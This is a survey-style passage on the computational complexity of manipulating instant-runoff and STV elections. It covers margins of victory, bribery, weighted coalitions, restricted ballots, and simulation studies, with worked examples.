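| *a, c, w, b, d* | d 33, c 11, w 10, a 7, b 6: b leaves | d 33, a 13, c 11, w 10: w leaves | d 33, c 21, a 13: a leaves | c 34, d 33: c wins |

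The last-round margin of the unchanged count is 12, but the true margin is 1. With five candidates, trying all 120 rankings is enough to find the right ballot. The same construction, applied to Bartholdi and Orlin's election for 100 triples and 30 objects, gives 534 candidates and 960,719 ballots. Determining whether the margin in that election is 1 would also determine whether the triples contain an exact cover.

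Deciding whether the margin is 1 is NP-hard, and it is also NP-complete because a single changed ballot is easy to check. Xia's proof works for any fixed way of breaking ties.

### Why a rough answer can be hard too

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate that is never below the true margin and never more than 50% above it. Such an estimate would be at most 1.5 if the true margin is 1, and at least 2 if the true margin is 2 or more. We could therefore use it to decide whether the margin is 1, which is NP-hard.

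The same argument works for every ratio below 2. It also works for underestimates, which an auditor would prefer. If an estimate never exceeds the margin and is always more than half of it, then it is at most 1 when the margin is 1 and greater than 1 when the margin is larger.

Xia states the result as "no polynomial-time 2-approximation", but the argument fails at a ratio of exactly 2. A 2-approximation algorithm may answer 2 whether the margin is 1 or 2. Ruling out such an algorithm would require elections in which the margin is either 1 or at least 3, and Xia proves only that the margin is at least 2 when the voter has no winning ballot. So the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within a factor of two, or of ten. That would often be good enough for a large election, since an official who knows that the margin is between 5,000 and 10,000 ballots has little use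 for the exact figure.

### Bribery and added ballots

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* studies constructive bribery, which aims to elect a chosen candidate. In destructive bribery, the briber only wants the current winner to lose. Under IRV, this is the same as the margin problem, so Xia's proof also shows that destructive bribery is NP-complete, even when the briber can change only one vote. The proof applies to constructive bribery too, because *c* is the only candidate who can replace *d* as the winner in the constructed election.

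Under other rules, one version can be harder than the other. In approval voting, where voters tick as many names as they like, Xia gives a fast algorithm for unseating the winner, but bribing voters to elect a chosen candidate is NP-complete.

Bribery and the margin can differ in difficulty when a rule elects several candidates. In *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, Reisch, Rothe and Schend constructed a rule that always elects one privileged candidate together with the winner of a knockout tournament among the rest. Bribery against the privileged candidate is trivial because no ballots affect that seat, while the margin problem is NP-complete because changing the set of winners means changing who wins the tournament. The rule is artificial, but it shows why the STV margin is defined in terms of the whole set of winners.

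Someone who stuffs a ballot box adds ballots instead of changing them. Xia proved that the IRV margin is never larger than the number of added ballots needed to stop the winner. Suppose *k* extra ballots would make *d* lose. Instead of adding them, write them over *k* of the ballots that rank *d* first. Compared with the stuffed election, the only difference is that *k* ballots for *d* are missing. As long as *d* is in the race, this lowers *d*'s tally and nobody else's, so the others leave in the same order and *d* leaves no later than before. (If *d* has no more than *k* first preferences, overwriting all of them is enough.)

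In the 86-ballot election, the margin is 3 changed ballots, but stopping A by adding ballots takes six. C must gain six votes on B before the third-last candidate is eliminated, and an added ballot closes that gap by only one vote, while a changed ballot can close it by two.

Xia also proved a bound in the other direction. Adding one copy of every possible ranking never changes an IRV result, since all remaining candidates gain equally in every round. A ballot-stuffer can therefore cancel an existing ballot by adding every ranking except that one, and then add the altered version. With $m$ candidates, this takes $m!$ added ballots for each one changed, so a good approximation of either number gives an approximation of the other that is worse by a factor of up to $m!$. Xia suggests that this may be tolerable because political elections have few candidates, but with ten candidates the factor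 exceeds the number of ballots in most elections.

### What makes IRV harder than other rules

Anyone trying to change a result has to decide which ballots to alter and what to write on them. Both decisions are easy for rules that add up points. If *d* is the winner and *c* the rival, the best replacement is always a ballot with *c* first and *d* last, and the best ballots to replace are those that favour *d* over *c* by the most points. For each rival, Xia's algorithm sorts the ballots by that difference and replaces the top *k*. It tries every rival at *k* = 1, then at *k* = 2, and so on until *d* no longer wins.

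Under the Borda count on the 86 ballots, with B placed last on the ten that leave B out, C wins with 187 points to A's 181. On 46 ballots C is one place above A, and rewriting one of these with A first and C last narrows the gap by four points. It takes two such changes to put A ahead, so the Borda margin is 2.

Under maximin, which scores candidates by their worst head-to-head result, computing the margin is NP-complete in general. But the best replacement ballot still ranks *c* first and *d* last, so one can quickly check whether the margin is 1 by trying that replacement on every ballot for every rival. The gap between the two highest maximin scores also gives a good estimate of the margin. If a head-to-head result is the number of votes for a candidate minus the number against, changing one ballot moves each score by at most two. The gap therefore closes by at most four per ballot, so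 the margin is at least a quarter of the gap. Changing a number of ballots equal to half the gap is always enough, provided those ballots all ranked *d* above the opponent against whom *d* does worst. Half the gap is therefore an estimate that is never more than twice the true margin.

Xia's results for the main rules are as follows:

| Rule | Is the margin 1? | Is it at most *k*, for any *k*? | Fast estimates |
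|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality, approval | Easy | Easy | Not needed |
| Plurality with runoff | Easy | Easy | Not needed |
| Maximin | Easy | NP-complete | Within a factor of 2 |
| Copeland | Easy | NP-complete | Within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates |
| IRV | NP-complete | NP-complete | None within a factor below 2, unless P = NP |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | None within a factor below 2, unless P = NP |

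In the elections in Xia's proof, any ballot that ranks *d* first can be the one altered, so the only difficulty is choosing its new ranking. Putting *c* first may fail, as it does in the 67-ballot election. Ranked pairs also builds its result in steps, though without eliminations. It goes through the head-to-head contests from most to least decisive and fixes the order of each pair unless that contradicts the orders it has already fixed.

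Plurality with runoff is a closer comparison. This rule eliminates all candidates except the two with the most first preferences at once, and the majority decides between those two. It resembles IRV without the middle rounds, but its margin is easy to compute. For each *k*, Xia's algorithm first checks whether *k* changes can push *d* out of the top two. If they cannot, it takes each rival *c* in turn and tries every possible threshold $\ell$, requiring that *c* have at least $\ell$ first preferences and that nobody other than *c* and *d* have more than $\ell$. The threshold determines which changes to make. Candidates above $\ell$ must lose their excess ballots to *c*, preferably ballots that rank *d* above *c*, because changing these also helps *c* in the runoff. The algorithm uses any remaining changes to turn ballots for *d* into ballots for *c*, then checks whether *c* at least ties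 with *d* head to head.

On the 86 ballots, A and B reach the runoff with 40 and 21 first preferences, and C just misses it with 20. Moving C above B on a single [B, C, A, D] ballot puts C in the runoff with 21 votes to B's 20, and C beats A by 46 to 40. The margin under plurality with runoff is therefore 1. The same change does not alter the winner under IRV, because D's five ballots then transfer to B, who overtakes C by 25 to 21.

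The threshold works for a top-two runoff because each eliminated candidate affects the count only in the first round. Under IRV, ballots transferred from an eliminated candidate can keep another candidate in the count after the second round, and that can change who survives the fifth. Ten candidates can form only 45 possible runoff pairs, but IRV can eliminate them in millions of different orders.

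Under IRV, it can also be hard to choose which ballots to alter, even when there is no choice about what to write on them. In *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections*, Maushagen, Neveling and colleagues (2018) studied bribers who may only move one particular candidate up or down, at a price that depends on the voter and the distance. They proved this problem NP-complete under IRV for both directions. One of their examples has six objects and six triples, with a candidate for each, plus a candidate *p* whom the briber supports. All thirteen candidates have four first preferences. The briber can afford to move *p* from second place to first on two ballots, and each move takes one vote from a different triple's candidate.

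This version of IRV eliminates all candidates tied for last place together. The two weakened candidates go out first, and each passes one vote to each object candidate in its triple. If the two triples cover all six objects, every object candidate rises to five votes and outlasts the other four triple candidates, and *p* wins. If the two triples miss an object, its candidate goes out early and passes votes to another object candidate, who beats *p* by 42 to 10 in the last round. The briber must therefore pick the right two ballots out of six, and with more triples this becomes exact cover again.

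Maushagen and colleagues also found shift bribery NP-complete under plurality with runoff, so such problems can be hard even with a single round of elimination. However, their version of the rule admits every candidate who ties for a place in the runoff, so the runoff can have far more than two candidates.

### Hard even when nobody changes a ballot

Ties can make an IRV winner hard to compute even without manipulation or error. In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia proposed treating every way of breaking a tie as a "parallel universe" and calling a candidate a winner if he or she wins in at least one. In their example with six voters, two rank the candidates ABC, and the other four rank them BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. All three candidates start with two votes. If A is eliminated, B beats C by 4 to 2. If B is eliminated, A and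 C tie at three votes each, and if C is eliminated, A and B tie at three each. So any of the three can win.

One can follow every branch by hand when there are three candidates, but with many candidates each tie can multiply the number of branches. Conitzer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate wins in at least one branch is NP-complete. Even finding the winners of the original election would therefore be hard without a fixed order for breaking ties, which is the main reason Xia fixed one before defining the margin.

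With a fixed order, a single count is fast but may be difficult to speed up further. According to *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025), the problem is P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems that have a fast method. Researchers believe that such problems gain little from spreading the work over many processors. This fits how the count works, since where a ballot goes in round ten depends on the first nine eliminations.

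*How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) compares how hard it is, under IRV and other rules, for a chairperson to make a chosen candidate win by breaking ties. This task is easy under scoring rules, Copeland and maximin, but NP-complete under IRV and Baldwin's rule. Nanson's rule, like Baldwin's, has several rounds and uses Borda scores, but the task is easy under it. Each round removes every candidate with a below-average score at once, so the chairperson has no choices to make between rounds. The paper also shows that this kind of control is hard even under some rules with only two stages.

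Ties also explain a result that at first looks stronger than Xia's. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) proves that, with a single seat, it is NP-hard to tell whether swapping two neighbouring names on one ballot can change the outcome. An election with 1,000 ballots and 20 candidates has only 19,000 such swaps, so if the tie-breaking order were fixed, one could run the count for each. The proof translates the tie-breaking problem into the swap problem, so the hardness comes from the count itself rather than the search for a swap.

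Ties that can change the winner are not especially rare in small elections. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) reports that 9.2% of the elections in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, have more than one possible IRV winner. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) describes finding all the possible winners as NP-hard but "still tractable in practice".

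### From one seat to several

Blom and colleagues point out that computing exact margins is at least as hard for STV as for IRV because, as with manipulation, the general problem includes the single-seat case. With one seat, the Droop quota is the smallest majority of the ballots. STV seats a candidate who reaches it, and IRV would elect the same candidate a few rounds later, since a candidate with a majority can't come last.

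This argument does not prove hardness for elections with, for instance, exactly three seats. A method could in principle be fast for three seats and slow for one, so ruling that out would take a separate proof. It would be surprising, though, if extra seats made the problem easier. Surplus transfers give ballots fractional values that depend on the order of events, so someone searching for the smallest change must track more than under IRV.

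## When the problems become easy: few candidates and restricted ballots

The hardness proofs for strategic ballots and for margins use elections in which the number of candidates keeps growing, and 100 triples already require more than 500 candidates. Most ballot papers list between three and twenty names. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a hardness result matters little for such elections if some method's running time is exponential only in the number of candidates, and only mildly exponential. They gave such a method for a single strategic voter under IRV.

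### Following the count instead of trying every ballot

Conitzer and colleagues start the count with the voter's ballot blank and add a name only when it changes which candidate is eliminated, rather than testing every ranking she could submit. At any point in the count, her ballot is either free or committed to a remaining candidate.

1. If her ballot is free, find the candidate with the smallest tally among the other ballots. A vote for anyone else would leave this candidate at the bottom, so the only decision is whether to rescue this one.
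2. If her vote is not enough for a rescue, the candidate leaves and her ballot stays free.
3. If her vote is enough, split the search in two. In one branch she lets the candidate go and her ballot stays free. In the other she supports the candidate, somebody else leaves, and her ballot is now committed.
4. A committed ballot allows no new choice, because it counts for the rescued candidate for as long as that candidate stands. Run the count as usual until the candidate leaves, at which point her ballot is free again.

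Every branch ends with a winner, and these winners are all the candidates she can elect. The ballot for a branch lists the candidates she rescued, in the order she rescued them, followed by the winner.

In the earlier election with 33 ballots, the strategic voter wants *c* to win. The first-round tallies are *c* 11, *w* 10, *a* 6 and *b* 6, and the tie-breaking rule would eliminate *a*. If she votes for *a*, *b* is eliminated instead, so the search splits into two branches, one for each elimination.

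- If she lets *a* go, *w* rises to 16 and *b* is last with 6. One vote cannot save *b*, whose ballots also go to *w*. Then *w* leads *c* by 22 to 11 and wins.
- If she rescues *a*, *b* leaves and *a* rises to 13, including her vote. Her ballot is committed, *w* leaves with 10, and *c* beats *a* by 21 to 13.

So she can elect only *w* or *c*. The search forked once, while testing every ranking would have taken 24 full counts.

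To bound the work in general, let $T(k)$ be the largest number of steps the search can take when $k$ candidates remain and her ballot is free, and $T_0(k)$ the same number when it is committed. A free ballot may lead to two branches, and a committed one leads to a single branch in which it is at best free again after the next elimination:

$$T(k) \le 1 + T(k-1) + T_0(k-1), \qquad T_0(k) \le 1 + T(k-1).$$

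Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

$$T(k) \le 2 + T(k-1) + T(k-2).$$

Apart from the 2, this is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about $(1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$ per term. Each step of the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of candidates $m$ plus the number of voters $n$, so the running time is $O((m+n)\cdot 1.62^m)$. If she could make a new choice in every round, the factor would be 2 instead of 1.62.

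| Candidates | Complete rankings | $1.618^m$ | Most steps the recurrence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 123 | 231 |
| 20 | about 2.4 quintillion | 15,127 | 28,655 |

The comparison understates the search's advantage over the exhaustive method, because testing one ranking takes a whole count, while a step of the search handles only one round. Even with twenty candidates, a laptop can finish the search quickly.

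Conitzer and colleagues also constructed elections in which the search does grow this fast. The first candidate has one first preference, the second has two, and so on. Supporters of all the other candidates rank the last candidate second. If ties go to the lower-numbered candidate, the voter can always save the bottom candidate from elimination, but only for one round. The search visits every branch, even though the last candidate wins in all of them when there are three or more candidates.

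In a large public election, the bottom two candidates are rarely within one vote of each other, and Conitzer and colleagues thought it unlikely that the search would split more than once. But Bartholdi and Orlin's elections contain an exact tie for every triple, so a list of 100 triples produces at least $2^{100}$ branches. The method therefore doesn't contradict their theorem. The method also works when voters have different weights, as long as only one of them votes strategically.

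### Coalitions of equal voters

If the members of a coalition have equal votes, only the number of ballots with each ranking matters, not who casts them. With $m$ candidates there are $m!$ rankings, and a coalition of $k$ voters can use each of them between 0 and $k$ times, which gives at most $(k+1)^{m!}$ combinations. For a fixed $m$ this is a polynomial in $k$. The coalition can run the count for each combination, so Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the problem is in P.

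The number of combinations to test is polynomial but can still be enormous. A coalition of 100 has about 97 million with three candidates and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ with four. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of methods. In the first, the number of candidates appears in the exponent of the input size, which generally makes these methods impractical even for few candidates. In the second, called "fixed-parameter" methods, the exponent stays the same as the number of candidates grows, and only a multiplying factor increases.

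A fixed-parameter method for IRV searches through elimination orders instead of combinations of ballots. It checks each order in which the coalition's favourite comes last, round by round. In each round, it commits just enough coalition ballots to keep every other remaining candidate level with or above the one due to be eliminated. Ballots committed to a candidate become free again when that candidate is eliminated. If a round needs more ballots than the coalition has free, the order is impossible.

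In the 86-ballot election, suppose six extra voters want C to win and ties are broken in their favor. They try the elimination order D, B, A, C, where the last candidate listed wins. D already has the fewest votes and is eliminated without their help. In the second round, C has 20 votes and B has 26, so all six of their ballots must count for C. B is then eliminated, B's 26 ballots transfer to C, and C beats A by 52 to 40. Only six elimination orders end with C, whereas the six voters can combine their ballots in 475,020 ways.

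*Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) reports that the best exact method for coalitional manipulation was still one from 2007, whose running time grows as $m!\,n$ for $m$ candidates and $n$ voters. Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible elimination orders, which is manageable, but twenty have far too many to list.

That method comes from *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Coleman and Teague, 2007), which showed that manipulating IRV with equally weighted votes is hard only if the numbers of voters and candidates can both grow. The problem is also easy when there are few voters, because there can't be more candidates with first preferences than there are voters. Suppose two members of a nine-person committee want to influence a choice among 200 applicants. They have 40,000 possible pairs of first choices.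 For each pair, at most nine applicants have any first preferences. The rest are eliminated with no ballots to transfer, so only the order of the remaining applicants still matters.

### Elimination orders as integer programs

Once we fix an elimination order, we can also write the whole question as a list of inequalities. Call the order $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_m$. In round $i$, let $t_i(c)$ be candidate $c$'s tally from the ballots of voters outside the coalition. Let $x_R$ be the unknown number of coalition ballots with ranking $R$. For $e_i$ to leave in round $i$, every other remaining candidate $c$ must satisfy

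$$t_i(e_i) + \sum_{R \text{ counts for } e_i} x_R \;\le\; t_i(c) + \sum_{R \text{ counts for } c} x_R .$$

The $x_R$ must also add up to the size of the coalition. The order determines who is standing in each round, so we know in advance which candidate each ranking counts for, and the inequalities contain only sums of unknowns. Finding whole numbers that satisfy them is an integer program. If we did not fix the order, the candidate a ballot counts for would depend on the unknowns.

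The same kind of program can compute the margin of victory. The unknowns are the numbers of ballots of each kind removed and added, and the program minimises the total number of changes. Solving it for every elimination order that ends with a new winner and taking the smallest answer gives the margin. Later work on computing exact margins for real ballots starts from the same inequalities.

Hendrik Lenstra proved in the 1980s that integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time. Fixing the number of candidates also fixes the numbers of orders and unknowns, so the margin can be computed in polynomial time. *Election Attacks with Few Candidates* (2014) lists several general theorems of this type for voting rules that can be expressed by linear inequalities or integer programs. They cover swap bribery and a mixture of adding, deleting and changing votes.

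These theorems are more useful for classifying problems than for solving them. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) uses the same kind of loop over integer programs for two other rules and describes the multiplying factor as too large for practical use. The factor is often double-exponential in the number of candidates, according to *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*. It is large for IRV because there is one unknown per ranking, which gives 3.6 million unknowns for ten candidates, and Lenstra's method takes time exponential in the number of unknowns.

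### Voters with unequal weights

Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and a party group in a parliament may vote as a bloc. When such voters form a coalition, it does matter who casts which ballot, and the counting argument for equal voters no longer works. Conitzer and colleagues found how many candidates it takes for the problem to become NP-complete under each of the common rules:

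| Rule | Electing a given candidate | Blocking a given candidate |
|---|---|---|
| IRV, plurality with runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda, veto (fewest last places wins) | 3 | Always easy |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 | Always easy |
| Plurality, knockout with a known draw | Always easy | Always easy |

With two candidates, all of these rules reduce to a majority vote and are easy to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm's earlier paper, *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, had proved that blocking under IRV is hard, but only for four or more candidates.

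The proofs use the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Given whole numbers that add up to $2K$, the problem is to decide whether some of them add up to exactly $K$. For 1, 2, 3 and 4 the answer is yes, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. For 1, 1, 2 and 6 the answer is no, because 6 is more than half the total.

To turn such a list into an election between *a*, *b* and *p*, give the coalition one voter for each number, with twice that number as the voter's weight. The coalition then has a total weight of $4K$ and wants to elect *p*. The other votes are as follows, with the example column for $K=5$:

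| Weight | Ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $6K-1$ | *b, p, a* | 29 |
| $4K$ | *a, b, p* | 20 |
| $4K$ | *p, a, b* | 20 |

The coalition needs *b* to leave first. If *a* leaves first, *b* receives 20 more votes and has at least 49 out of 89, a majority. So *a* and *p* must both get past 29, and each needs at least 10 of the coalition's 20 votes. This means the members must split into two groups of equal weight. With weights 2, 4, 6 and 8 they can, and then *a* and *p* have 30 votes each, *b* leaves with 29, and *p* beats *a* by 59 to 30. With weights 2, 2, 4 and 12 no equal split exists, so *p* cannot win.

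The construction for blocking a candidate *h* is similar. Outside the coalition, *a* and *b* each have $6K$ votes with *h* second, and *h* has $8K-1$ first preferences. If *h* survives the first round, the next transfer gives *h* a majority. To eliminate *h* in the first round, the coalition must raise both *a* and *b* to $8K$ votes, which again requires splitting its votes equally between them.

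Blocking *h* is much easier under Borda, Copeland and maximin. For each possible replacement, the coalition checks whether *h* loses when all coalition members rank the replacement first and *h* last. If *h* wins every time, no other votes by the coalition can block *h*. These checks are enough because extra support never lowers a candidate's score under these rules. Under IRV, the coalition may need to split its votes between two candidates so that neither is eliminated before *h*.

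Public elections give every voter one vote, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. The theorems also depend on large weights. If the weights are small, one can solve the partition problem with a table of the totals that the first voter can reach, then the first two voters, and so on. The number of entries is about the number of voters times their total weight, which becomes unmanageable only when the weights have many digits.

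Weighted coalitions still affect what a single voter can work out when she is unsure how others will vote. Suppose a forecaster knows some of the votes and treats each of the others as equally likely to be any ranking. The probability that *p* wins is above zero exactly when the voters whose rankings are unknown could elect *p* by acting as a coalition. Conitzer and colleagues used this to prove that, even with three candidates, it is NP-hard to decide whether that probability is above zero. The result extends to voters with equal votes if some of them are certain to vote alike, since a bloc of 1,000 such voters is equivalent to one voter with a weight of 1,000. An individual voter with such partial knowledge therefore also faces an NP-hard problem.

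### Ballots that rank only some candidates

Few voters rank every candidate when they do not have to. In the 1992 general election, the 43,941 voters in Dublin North ranked a median of four of the twelve candidates, and only 8.3% ranked all twelve, according to *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*. The paper also proved that if an IRV coalition can elect a candidate with short ballots, it can elect the same candidate with complete ones. Both hardness results for electing a candidate therefore still hold when voters may rank only some of the candidates. One result covers a single voter with many candidates, and the other covers a weighted coalition with three candidates.

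In *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*, Menon and Larson (2015) generalised the weighted result to every rule that repeatedly removes the lowest scorer under a points system, except the one based on veto. For these rules, deciding whether a weighted coalition can elect a given candidate is NP-complete with three or more candidates. But short ballots make some other rules easier to manipulate. Under maximin, a weighted coalition that wants to elect *p* only needs to check whether *p* wins when every member lists *p* alone.

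Some jurisdictions limit how many candidates a voter may rank. With twenty candidates and a limit of five, a voter has 1,984,000 possible ballots instead of 2.4 quintillion complete rankings. For any fixed limit, the number of possible ballots grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, so a single voter can test them all in polynomial time. Bartholdi and Orlin's proof does not apply here because their voter needs one place on her ballot for every triple.

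Han, Marian and Xia (2023), in *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes*, studied the same question for officials waiting for late ballots who want to know which candidates can still win. New York City, for example, took a month to certify its 2021 primary, largely because of absentee ballots. Han and colleagues proved that, with a fixed limit on ballot length and equally weighted votes, the question is in P if either the number of candidates or the number of missing ballots is fixed. If both can grow, it is NP-complete under IRV for every limit of two or more names. With a limit of one, IRV becomes plurality voting and the question is easy.

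Han and colleagues' proof adapts Bartholdi and Orlin's election to short ballots. In the original, one missing ballot could select many triples because each candidate it saved from elimination was eliminated soon afterwards, and the ballot then transferred to its next choice. Han and colleagues removed the candidates that made this possible. Each missing ballot now stays with the candidate it saves and can select only one triple, so the new election has as many missing ballots as an exact cover has triples.

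### Voters arranged along one line

Voters have single-peaked preferences if the candidates can be ordered on a line, for example from left to right, so that on each side of her favourite, every voter prefers closer candidates to more distant ones. With three candidates, no voter then ranks the middle one last. In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) proved that many manipulation and election-control problems that are NP-hard in general become easy for such voters. They described single-peakedness as a widely studied but extreme model, since some voters care about something else even in a society focused on one issue.

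Weighted coalitions under IRV are an exception. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, proved that with three or more candidates, it is NP-hard to decide whether such a coalition can elect a given candidate, and also whether it can block one. This holds even if every voter, including the coalition, must cast a single-peaked ballot and everyone knows the order of the candidates on the line.

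The proof needs only a small change to the three-candidate election above. In that election, each candidate is last on some ballots, so no line fits everyone's preferences. If the 20 ballots reading *p, a, b* become *p, b, a*, the line *a, b, p* fits them all. The coalition can still eliminate *b* only by giving half its weight to *a* and half to *p*. If it fails, *b* wins whichever of the other two is eliminated first. The same election settles both questions because electing *p* and blocking *b* each require an equal split. Politically, *b* is a centrist who would beat either rival head to head, and the coalition is trying to strengthen both wings just enough to eliminate *b*.

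Under Borda with three candidates, weighted manipulation is NP-complete in general but easy if the ballots are complete and single-peaked. Menon and Larson (2015), in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, showed that the problem becomes NP-complete again if voters may leave candidates unranked and a shorter ballot gives its first choice fewer points.

Walsh's theorem does not cover a single voter with an ordinary vote in an election with many candidates. Bartholdi and Orlin's proof does not cover this case either if preferences must be single-peaked. The top two candidates on a single-peaked ballot must be neighbours on the line, and a candidate has at most two neighbours, so *w* can come second to at most two different candidates. But in the elections used in the proof, *w* comes second to $d_0$, $d_1$, and so on for every object.

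### What NP-hardness says about running time

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method that works for every election only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness does not imply that the running time must grow by a constant factor with each added candidate, or that 1.62 is the smallest possible growth factor for a single voter.

The exponential time hypothesis would have supported finer lower bounds of that kind, through translations of logical formulas into elections. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The refutation removes that support but does not by itself give a faster method for elections.

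## How often manipulation is possible and hard to find: probability theorems and simulations

An election can be safe from strategic voting either because no voter or group could get a better result by casting different ballots, or because such ballots exist but nobody can find them in time. NP-hardness concerns only the second reason, and only in the worst case. To learn how often manipulation is possible and how long the search usually takes, researchers study typical elections, with ballots drawn from a random model or from real data. The answers depend heavily on which source they choose.

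### One voter's search

Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, measured how much searching a single voter must do under IRV. He used an improved version of the branching search by Conitzer and colleagues. The program abandons a branch as soon as the voter's chosen candidate goes out, and it stops at the first ballot that works. The ballots came from four sources:

- In the uniform model, which theorists call impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely and voters choose independently.
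- In the urn model, each ballot drawn goes back into the urn with extra copies of itself, so voters tend to agree. The second voter has a 50% chance of copying the first.
- Ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.
- A hiring committee at the University of California at Irvine had cast ten ballots over three candidates.

Walsh built larger elections from the two real sets by drawing the same ballots repeatedly and duplicating candidates, with the duplicates in random order. The experiments went up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, with 1,000 elections for each combination of sizes.

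The search still grew exponentially with the number of candidates, but very slowly. Each extra candidate multiplied the work by about 1.008 with uniform ballots and about 1.001 in the urn model, compared with a guaranteed limit of 1.62. Over 128 candidates, 1.008 compounds to less than 3, while 1.62 compounds to more than $10^{26}$. The search on real ballots also stayed far below the limit. Walsh's program settled each of several million elections within a few minutes, and most within seconds.

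Neither random nor real ballots seem to produce the long chains of near-ties that make the search slow on Bartholdi and Orlin's elections. In many other NP-complete problems, the hard cases cluster around a sharp boundary between solvable and unsolvable cases. Walsh looked for such a boundary here and found only a gradual change, with no cluster of hard elections.

He conjectured that a single voter can easily settle the question in any IRV election with up to a hundred voters and candidates. Bartholdi and Orlin's construction doesn't contradict this, since even its 34-candidate example needs 1,671 other ballots.

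The experiments also show that the voter's chance of success falls as voters or candidates are added, and is substantial only when there are few of both. But Walsh picked her target candidate at random and counted a success even if that candidate would have won anyway, so his curves do not measure how often a voter gains by lying. He left open whether the problem is also easy in practice for coalitions.

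### A simple method for most rules

Walsh's program exploits the way IRV eliminates candidates, so one might still hope to design some other rule that is hard to manipulate in most elections. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, argued that no sensible rule is likely to achieve this. Their method needs to know nothing about the rule except how to run a count:

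1. Let the manipulators cast any ballots at all, and call the winner *x*.
2. For each other candidate *y* in turn, have every manipulator rank *y* first and *x* last, and count again.
3. Stop as soon as somebody other than *x* wins.

With twenty candidates, the method takes at most twenty counts. It finds every candidate the manipulators can elect if they can elect exactly two and the election is weakly monotone. An election is weakly monotone if, whenever the manipulators can elect a candidate *y*, no other candidate *x* wins when they all rank *y* first and *x* last.

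For the proof, suppose *x* and *y* are the only candidates the manipulators can elect. When they rank *y* first and *x* last, weak monotonicity keeps *x* from winning. No third candidate can win either, so *y* wins.

If 90% of the manipulable elections under some rule meet both conditions, the method succeeds in at least 90% of them, so finding a manipulation under that rule can't usually be hard. The theorem doesn't establish how many elections meet the conditions, but Conitzer and Sandholm argued that most should. They reasoned that ranking a candidate higher ought to help that candidate, or the ballots lose their meaning. They also reasoned that candidates' totals spread apart as an electorate grows, so a few votes may close the gap between the top two but will rarely close the gaps among the top three.

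IRV can violate weak monotonicity, as in the earlier 33-ballot election. The voter there can elect only *w* or *c*, yet *w* wins when she ranks *c* first and *w* last. The method still works in this election. She starts with a ballot for *w*, and *w* wins. She then tries *c* first, and *w* wins again. When she tries *a* first and *w* last, *c* wins. But in Bartholdi and Orlin's 533-candidate election, the method tests at most 533 ballots, while the voter has $2^{100}$ patterns of choices.

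Conitzer and Sandholm tested the conditions on simulated elections in which each voter has about a 60% chance of agreeing with a "correct" ranking on each pair of candidates. They drew 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates and one manipulator, the share that met both conditions approached 100% for every rule as the number of voters rose into the hundreds. With random ballots, the share still rose above 70%.

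With five candidates, the success rate approached 100% for every rule except IRV. Conitzer and Sandholm attributed IRV's lower rate at least partly to their cautious test, which counted an IRV election as a failure whenever the manipulators could change who was eliminated in two or more rounds. The evidence is therefore weakest for IRV with more than three candidates. It also provides little information about speed, because a voter facing five candidates can try all 120 rankings.

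A designer can get around the argument by sometimes letting weak candidates win. One such rule picks two candidates at random and elects whichever of them wins head to head. No voter gains by lying under this rule, but in a ten-way race, a candidate who would beat each of the other nine has only a 20% chance of winning.

### How large the margin usually is

A single voter in a large electorate hardly ever has a strategic ballot available, even if one is easy to find when it exists. This follows from a theorem by Xia about the margin of victory.

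The theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates and $n$ voters who draw their ballots independently from the same probabilities, with some chance of every ranking. One of two things then happens as $n$ grows. Either the margin is of the order of $\sqrt n$, meaning that for any desired level of confidence short of certainty there is a constant $\beta$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sqrt n \;\le\; \text{margin} \;\le\; \beta\sqrt n,$$

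or there is a constant $\beta > 0$ such that the margin is at least $\beta n$ with a probability that tends to 1. Xia proved this for IRV, Borda, maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs and several other rules.

Xia illustrates the theorem with a majority vote between two candidates. If a million voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, half the difference between the totals is typically around 500. If each voter chooses the first candidate with 51% probability, it is around 10,000. With a hundred times as many voters, the fair-coin figure grows tenfold and the 51% figure a hundredfold.

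Under IRV, the winner depends only on which candidate has the smallest tally $t_S(c)$ in each possible set $S$ of remaining candidates. Expected gaps between tallies grow in proportion to $n$, while random fluctuations grow like $\sqrt n$. The margin is therefore of order $\sqrt n$ only if two expected tallies are equal and the winner depends on which actual tally is larger.

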